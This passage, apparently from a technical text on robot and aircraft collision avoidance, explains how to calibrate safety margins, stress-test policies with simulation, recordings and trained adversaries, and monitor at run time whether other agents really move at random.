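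In *SPARC*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to deal with this by giving the predictor the car's position and speed as well as the pedestrian's position, and calibrating it on recordings of cars and pedestrians together. A controller then uses a control barrier function to keep the car outside the predicted region. The function rules out any action that would move the car too quickly toward the edge of the safe states. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk at up to 15 metres per second, and the predictor makes a new forecast every tenth of a second.

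Wang and colleagues guarantee that the car and pedestrian will be in a safe state at the next forecast with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. They score each calibration run by its largest error, so if the runs are exchangeable, the same margin covers all the forecasts in a new run with 95% probability. A separate 5% risk every tenth of a second would be useless, since it would allow an average of 15 failures in half a minute.

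Including the car in the forecast helps, because the predictor can learn that people behave differently when a car is close. But it doesn't fully restore exchangeability, because the new controller may bring the car into situations that were rare in the calibration runs, where the predictor's errors could be larger. The designer can record new runs with the new controller and recalculate the margin, but the new margin changes how the car drives, which may change how pedestrians respond. Wang and colleagues also assume that a pedestrian's behaviour depends only on the current situation and follows the same rule over time. People who learn over several weeks that the car always gives way would violate that assumption.

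The joint forecast is still better than calibrating on pedestrians alone. For a system that keeps changing its behaviour, a designer could calibrate on runs with the final controller, then keep that controller fixed while relying on the guarantee.

### Choosing how much to allow for

Every method in this section has at least one setting that shifts its assumptions toward random movement or toward the worst case. Designers can use data to determine some of these settings, but must use judgement for others.

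| Method | Setting | How the designer can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain share of aimed agents | Upper limit on the share | Upper confidence limit from observed encounters |
| Robust dynamic programming with several models | Which models to include | Range of estimates from different places or periods |
| Interval probabilities | Lower and upper limits for each move | Confidence limits from recorded moves |
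| Wasserstein ambiguity set | Radius around the recorded frequencies | Sample size and the required confidence that the set contains the true distribution |
| Reachability with likely actions | Threshold below which an action is left out | Judgement, checked against recorded behaviour |
| Conformal prediction | Acceptable failure probability *α* | The safety requirement, with the width of the margin then following from the calibration errors |

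The designer may not need much data. In the corridor, suppose the designer can tell afterwards which walkers were heading for the robot's cell, perhaps because they used a door beside it. If none of 67 walkers was, the designer can be 95% confident that less than 4.4% of all walkers head for the cell. If one was, the same conclusion requires 107 walkers. Measuring the probability of a step toward the cell accurately enough to justify crossing takes more observations, about 290 independent steps if the true value is close to 1/3.

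Conformal prediction requires far more calibration runs when the allowed failure probability is low. It requires at least 19 runs for a failure probability of 5%, and at least 999 for the corridor requirement's limit of 1 in 1,000. With fewer runs, the formula points past the end of the list of errors, and the margin becomes infinite.

Before collecting data, it often helps to compute the policy for several sizes of ambiguity set and see where the decision changes. If the robot does the same thing for every plausible size, the designer doesn't need to measure the size precisely. If the decision changes within the plausible range, as it does for the robot that must commit at the start, the designer can collect more data or give the robot a chance to look again.

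None of these sample sizes helps against an agent that changes its behaviour after data collection, such as a thief who has been watching the robot. If such an agent is a realistic possibility, the designer should include its moves in the set even if they are not in the records.

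## Testing the assumption before and during use

How well a policy computed against random movement performs depends on how accurately the model represents that movement. In *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010), researchers at Lincoln Laboratory warned that such a model may not represent the real world well enough, and that its errors could make the finished system vulnerable. A designer can look for these vulnerabilities by testing the system against movement that differs more and more from the design assumption.

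| Test | How the other agents move | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Matched noise | As in the design model | The calculation and the software work as intended |
| Wrong noise level | With the same kind of randomness, but more or less of it | A poor estimate of the noise does limited damage |
| Different model structure | As in a separate model, with turns, sustained manoeuvres or linked movements | The policy doesn't depend on independent draws, at least for the movements in that model |
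| Recorded behaviour | As real agents moved in the past | The policy copes with ordinary traffic of the kind in the records |
| Search for harmful behaviour | As a program chooses while looking for failures | That program found no failure in the time it had |

Running the tests in this order makes failures easier to explain, because little changes from one test to the next. If a policy fails against its own design model, the fault is in the code, the grid or the objective function, and it is too early for trials with real pedestrians.

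### Too much noise and too little

The aircraft policy from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had three near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in a million encounters when the simulated noise matched its model. They then ran two experiments in which the noise didn't match the model. The aircraft again approached almost head-on, and only the vertical noise varied from test to test. They simulated a million encounters at each noise level, which took about ten minutes on one processor.

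One experiment tested a single policy, designed for vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, in simulated airspace with noise levels from 0 to 15. With no noise, every encounter was heading for an NMAC, and both the policy and TCAS alerted every time and prevented them all. As the noise increased, some pairs of aircraft drifted apart without help, so alerts became less frequent at first, while NMACs became more frequent. The policy's alert rate was lowest at 8, the level it was designed for. Above that level, its performance worsened gradually but remained much better than that of TCAS.

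The reverse experiment fixed the noise in the airspace at 8 and compared policies designed for levels from 0 to 15. Those designed for more noise alerted more often and had fewer NMACs. The NMAC rate was already close to its minimum when the design level matched the true one, so designing for still more noise mostly added alerts. A designer who is unsure of the level should probably choose the higher estimate, because extra alerts are less serious than extra NMACs.

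An average over a million encounters can hide a small region where the policy is weak. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore also calculated the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states on their grid. Let *M*ₖ(*s*) be the expected number of NMACs in the next *k* steps from state *s*, which equals the probability of one if the encounter ends there. Then

*M*ₖ(*s*) = *m*(*s*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) *M*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

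where *m*(*s*) is 1 in an NMAC and 0 otherwise, and *π*(*s*) is the policy's action. This is the recursion that produced the policy, without the choice of action. The transition probabilities *T* can come from any model, so the designer can test a policy built for one noise level against another without simulating anything. The calculation took eight seconds. Simulating every state separately would have taken 17 years, even at one minute per state.

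The dangerous region grew and its edges blurred as the noise rose from 0 to 15. The risk changed smoothly with altitude and time, and no isolated pocket of danger appeared. However, every model drew a new acceleration each second, so the experiments did not test the assumption that successive accelerations are independent. That assumption matters more than the noise level when an agent keeps moving in one direction.

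### What a run of successes can bound

If a robot's true probability of a collision per crossing is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent crossings without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* crossings without a collision, the tester can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. Confirming the corridor requirement of at most 1 collision in 1,000 crossings therefore takes about 3,000 crossings without a collision. If one collision occurs during the trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs about 4,700 crossings in total.

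The trials must be independent. If the same 20 volunteers make all 3,000 crossings, the tester learns much less about the public than about those volunteers. The policy must also stay fixed during the trials. An engineer who adjusts it after each failure and reruns the same simulated walkers will eventually get a run with no failures, but the bound no longer applies. The final test therefore needs new walkers.

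The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. Suppose a software fault causes a collision whenever a walker approaches for 15 steps in a row. Someone walking to a door beside the robot would trigger the fault every time, but 3,000 random crossings will almost certainly miss it, because any given 15 random steps are all approaches only about once in 14 million times.

Small errors in the probabilities can also weaken the bound badly. Suppose each move has a true probability of at most 0.4 at every step, instead of exactly 1/3. Any 30-step sequence can then be up to 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as likely as it was in the tests. A 0.1% bound on the collision rate becomes about 24%. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone isn't enough to establish that.

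Very rare failures need another approach. As Katz and colleagues note, estimating a near mid-air collision probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous movements more common in the simulation and giving each failure less weight to compensate. For example, if walkers normally take each of three moves with probability 1/3, a tester could raise the probability of approaching to 2/3 and lower the other two to 1/6 each. Each approaching step then halves the weight of the run, and each step of another kind doubles it. A collision after eight approaching steps and two others counts as 1/64 of a collision. The average is still correct for the original walkers, but the estimate can be very unreliable if the tester makes the wrong movements common. The cross-entropy method therefore adjusts the sampling probabilities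 over several rounds, using the failures from earlier rounds.

### Movements from a different model

To test a model's structure, a designer needs movement that the model didn't generate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used their radar-based encounter model, in which accelerations are not independent from one second to the next. On these encounters, their ordinary policy had fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, even when they raised the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1, which made it alert much less often than TCAS. Its advantage therefore didn't depend on accelerations being white noise. However, the radar model describes only the airspace where its data were recorded, and the simulated pilots followed both systems' advisories.

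The movements of two aircraft can also be linked, and Katz and colleagues distinguish encounter models by whether they allow for this. Air traffic controllers speak to both crews in many encounters, so a correlated model generates the two flight paths jointly. For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller, an uncorrelated model generates each path separately, so designers can't use it to find the dangers of linked movement. New types of aircraft have no records, so designers must rely on expert judgement.

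*Adaptive Stress Testing* by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) collects figures for ACAS X that show how much the choice of encounters affects the result. The same version of the system had 17% fewer NMACs than TCAS on a set of 75 million simulated encounters, about 20% fewer on a set of six million, and 54% fewer on a set of 100,000. For an aircraft with TCAS, the encounters in the third set were roughly 100 to 200 times as dangerous as those in the other two. Chance can't explain the difference, because each set produced at least a thousand NMACs. A statement such as "half the risk of the old system" therefore means little without a description of the encounters.

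Changing the intruder's movement tests only one part of the model. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation has relied heavily on large sets of simulated encounters, with limited attention to sensor errors and differences between pilots. These can combine with unusual movement, so a system that copes with a sudden climb alone, or with a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond, may fail when both happen together.

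### Recordings and flight trials

Testing with recorded movements removes the need to invent a model of the other agents. In *Assessing the Robustness of a UAS Detect & Avoid Algorithm*, Allignol, Barnier and colleagues (2017) tested a collision-avoidance algorithm for unmanned aircraft near airports, using thousands of scenarios built from the recorded tracks of commercial flights. They added realistic errors to the position and velocity data the algorithm received.

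Recordings contain few collisions or near misses, the events that matter most. According to Katz and colleagues, jet transports now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, and fly a little over 75 million hours a year. At that rate, a year of worldwide traffic would probably contain none. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that near misses, though more common, are also scarce in radar data, partly because TCAS prevents them. They expected recordings to be most useful for adjusting the model and its costs.

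A recorded agent also can't react to the new system. If the policy commands the ownship to climb and the recorded intruder carries on as before, the test doesn't show what would happen if the intruder's pilot saw the climb and responded. Tests that replay pedestrian recordings around a new robot have the same problem. It matters least when the agent couldn't have noticed the system or had no time to respond.

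Live trials allow agents to react, but they provide too few encounters to measure a low failure rate. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters during development. If these encounters had been random and none had led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), they would have put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the NMAC rate. The rate in the set of six million simulated encounters was 0.017%. Katz and colleagues say that such flights are not meant to demonstrate that a system is safe enough. The team used them to correct the simulations, get feedback from pilots and find faults. Nine months of airline-style operations across the United States then led to further changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

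A designer of the corridor robot could run a similar test on a small scale, with a slow robot, a stop button and people who have not read the specification. It would be most useful to measure how people's steps depend on their earlier steps and on the robot, since the random model assumes they depend on neither.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random tests mostly produce uneventful encounters, while a worst-case search may return a failure so unlikely that an engineer would be right to ignore it. Adaptive stress testing tries to avoid both problems by searching for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

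In the method that Lee and colleagues describe, a learning program chooses the random events in a simulation, such as another aircraft's accelerations, while the system under test responds normally. The program scores each run as follows:

- At every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it adds a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it subtracts the closest distance between the agents.

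The distance penalty guides the program toward a failure until it finds one. After that, the sum of the logarithms is higher for more probable sequences, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In the corridor, two random steps that bring a walker straight to a parked robot have a log-probability of −2.2, and five steps by a longer route have −5.5, so the program would report the two-step collision.

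Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X. They had only the compiled software, which hid its internal state, so their program couldn't save a promising moment and return to it. Instead, the program chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the program could return to any moment by replaying the seeds from the start. It chose the seeds using Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly runs sequences that have scored well so far but also runs some it has rarely tried.

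The search covered 100 encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs of each. Both aircraft carried ACAS X, the sensors were perfect, and the pilots obeyed every advisory after a fixed delay. The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 encounters. The program was choosing the pilots' movements to cause an NMAC, so this is not an 18% failure rate. The other 82 encounters are inconclusive, because an NMAC may have been impossible from those starting positions or the program may have missed it.

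In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded. One pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the reversal came too late. In another encounter, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. Lee and colleagues consider this combination very unlikely in practice, yet its probability density under their model was about 12 times that of their altitude-crossing example. Densities for encounters with different starting positions and lengths are hard to compare, so an engineer still has to judge whether a reported failure is plausible.

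Some simulated pilots flew against an advisory throughout the response delay and then obeyed it. The search could find such cases because the model treats a pilot's movement during the delay as unrelated to the advisory. Pilots normally don't behave this way, but a crew at Überlingen flew against its advisory on a controller's instruction. A designer should ask what could cause such behaviour before dismissing it as a product of the search.

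The search results also depend on the model's probabilities. Under white noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared, accelerating at 3 feet per second squared in one direction for ten seconds has about 1/150 the probability density of steady flight. A pilot beginning an ordinary climb may do this. A search based on white noise would rank a failure involving such a climb too low, so the designer should use the most realistic encounter model available rather than the simple one used to compute the policy.

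An extension compares two systems by driving two simulations with the same seeds, one containing the new system and the other the old one. The program gets a bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one fails, so it searches for encounters in which only the new system fails. Lee and colleagues used this to compare ACAS X with TCAS. It would also suit an engineer who has changed one penalty in a policy and wants to know what the change broke.

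### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

Adaptive stress testing is still weighted towards behaviour that is likely under the designer's model. An opponent with something to gain may not care how unlikely its moves are under that model. A designer can imitate such an opponent by training a program to defeat the finished policy.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave and colleagues did this for simulated humanoid robots that played one-on-one games such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. The robots being tested, called victims, had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers then stopped each victim from learning further and trained a new opponent against it for at most 20 million steps.

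In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finishing line. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time, while a new one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground and moved its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over, often without touching it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner almost always won, so it had been falling because of what it observed the blocker doing.

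Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move. The trained opponents generally did better than both. Random and deliberate flailing may look alike to a person watching, but a policy can handle the random kind well and still have a weakness that only a search will find.

These victims had practised against skilled opponents. The robots in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) practised with a simulated human who chose every action with equal probability, which is closer to the random-movement assumption. The researchers trained five robots for 800,000 steps each, then trained three adversarial simulated humans against each robot. A road that neither could cross separated the robot from the human, so the human could affect the robot only through what the robot saw. The adversaries still disrupted the robots, and those trained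 against one robot also worked against others, so someone could prepare an attack without access to the target robot.

In the best-known case, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Although amateurs could beat the adversary, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It did this by leading KataGo into a type of position that the program misjudged. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

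These results concern particular systems from several years ago, and researchers have since tried to fix the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the bad positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with variants of the original trick.

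*Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, offers one explanation for such disappointing results. In the usual method, the attacker gains exactly what the robot loses, and each trains against the other. Nothing guarantees that the attacker keeps improving. If it stays weak, the robot learns to withstand weak attacks and may have no defence against stronger ones. The researchers instead give the attacker its own reward for causing safety failures, and train it to maximise

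(attacker's expected reward) − (robot's expected reward).

The attacker therefore has an incentive to cause falls and other safety failures, not just to lower the robot's score. A designer who uses this or any other adversarial training should run the final test with a newly trained attacker, because beating the attacker used in training is closer to passing a matched-noise test.

How much this matters depends on the setting. Training an attacker requires a fixed policy and a great many attempts, which an online program can get more easily than a pedestrian can. But the cafeteria customer who stayed in front of the robot needed only a few attempts, and people who share a corridor with a robot every day have plenty of time to learn how it behaves.

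### Watching for a walker who isn't random

Tests before use can't cover every change in behaviour, so the system can also check its assumption while it runs. In the corridor, a walker aimed at the robot's cell approaches at every step, while a random walker approaches a third of the time. Each approaching step therefore triples the odds that the walker is aimed. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% suspicion:

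| Approaching steps in a row | Odds that the walker is aimed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |

A robot that must commit before the walker's last two steps should take the detour when this probability exceeds about 4.4%. If the walker first appears four cells away and takes two steps toward the cell, the probability is 8.3%. The average penalty is then 3.70 for crossing and 3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If the walker first appears two cells away, as in the original example, the same two steps take it into the cell, and the robot gets the result of the check at the moment of the collision.

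Real people hesitate, so suppose an aimed walker approaches with probability 0.8 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.1. An approaching step now multiplies the odds that the walker is aimed by 2.4, and any other step multiplies them by 0.3. The break-even point also rises, to about 7.4%, because even an aimed walker may not arrive. Two approaching steps raise a 1% suspicion only to 5.5%, so the robot needs a third before it should turn off. A check that assumed aimed walkers never hesitate would wrongly rule one out altogether after a single pause.

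### False alarms

If 1% of walkers are aimed, then 10 out of 1,000 are, and all 10 take two approaching steps. About 110 of the 990 random walkers do the same, so about 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Responding to the alarms is still worthwhile, because the 120 detours have a total penalty of 360, compared with an average total of 444 for crossing in all those cases. A response with a larger penalty, such as shutting down the robot and calling an attendant, would need stronger evidence.

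The number of false alarms also depends on how long the check runs. A walker may choose a destination halfway along the corridor, so the designer might restart the count of approaching steps after every pause or step away. If two approaching steps in a row trigger the alarm, about 93% of random walkers set it off within 30 steps. If the alarm needs seven in a row, fewer than 1% do, but an aimed walker takes five more steps toward the robot before it reacts.

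Without restarts, a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 limits false alarms. If an agent moves at random, the chance that its moves will ever multiply the odds by *K* or more is at most 1/*K*, however long the system watches. A designer who will accept a false alarm from one random walker in 1,000 can set *K* to 1,000. In the corridor, if aimed walkers always step closer, an alarm then takes seven approaching steps, since six multiply the odds by only 729.

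Like a forecast with a list of goals, this check can detect only the alternatives the designer gave it. A broader check tests whether a movement is unlikely under the random model, without specifying what the agent wants. For example, only about 0.2% of random walkers are eight or more cells from where they started after ten steps, while someone who walks steadily in either direction is always at least that far away.

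Records from many encounters can reveal changes that a single encounter would not. If all walkers move randomly, about 11% start with two approaching steps. If one walker in ten is aimed, the figure rises to 20%. Among 200 walkers, that is 40 instead of about 22, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. A robot that makes 50 crossings a day and meets one walker each time could detect this change within four days.

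Aviation has a similar arrangement. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast the details whenever they tell a crew to manoeuvre. Regulators, operators and researchers use these messages to change the system, its procedures or pilots' training. Their study of TCAS alerts also helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts.

### A fallback that can still work

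An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose an intruder begins a steady acceleration of 3 feet per second squared 20 seconds before closest approach. A check that allows one false alarm in 1,000 needs about 14 seconds to distinguish this from white noise with a standard deviation of 3, even if it measures the acceleration perfectly and starts counting at the right moment. The pilot takes another five seconds to respond, which leaves one second for the ownship to move about 4 feet at a quarter of gravity. A check that allows one false alarm in 20 would leave 14 seconds, or nine after the pilot responds. The ownship could then move more than 300 feet if it kept accelerating, or roughly 270 if it stopped accelerating at 2,500 feet per minute, but the intruder would have moved 600 feet by closest approach.

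The designer should therefore work out how much time and space the fallback needs, and whether the check can trigger it before they run out. If it can't, the system can check whether the fallback would still work, without judging whether the agent is random. At each step, it continues with its ordinary policy only if the fallback would still work after the most harmful next move in the movement set. Otherwise it uses the fallback immediately. The corridor robot that looks again after one step already follows such a rule, since it turns off only when a walker's next move could cause a collision.

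Engineers often want the fallback to be a simple rule that people can inspect. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016), Zachary Sunberg and colleagues start from such a rule for small aircraft. It extends the intruder's path in a straight line, finds every heading that would keep the two aircraft at least a set distance apart, and picks the one closest to the direction of the destination. If no heading would keep that distance, it picks the one that gives the greatest separation, so the rule always gives a heading.

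With a fixed distance, the rule is safe only if the distance is large, which makes the aircraft leave its course more often than necessary. Sunberg and colleagues use dynamic programming to adjust the distance during the encounter, within a range that engineers already trust. The simple rule is always in control, rather than taking over only after an alarm, and the optimised part can change only the distance. A fault in the random model could therefore lead to a poor choice of distance, but not to a manoeuvre outside the trusted rule.

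The rule itself depends on a straight-line forecast, which is least reliable when an intruder manoeuvres. The researchers also tested the system only with the kind of noise used in its design. Before using it as a fallback, a designer would need to test it against the intruders that set off the alarm, including ones that turn toward the ownship.

A single event can also make both the policy and its fallback fail. For example, a crowd leaving a lecture may fill both the corridor and the detour. The robot should then be able to stop, and testers should check that it can do so with a crowd around it and both routes blocked.
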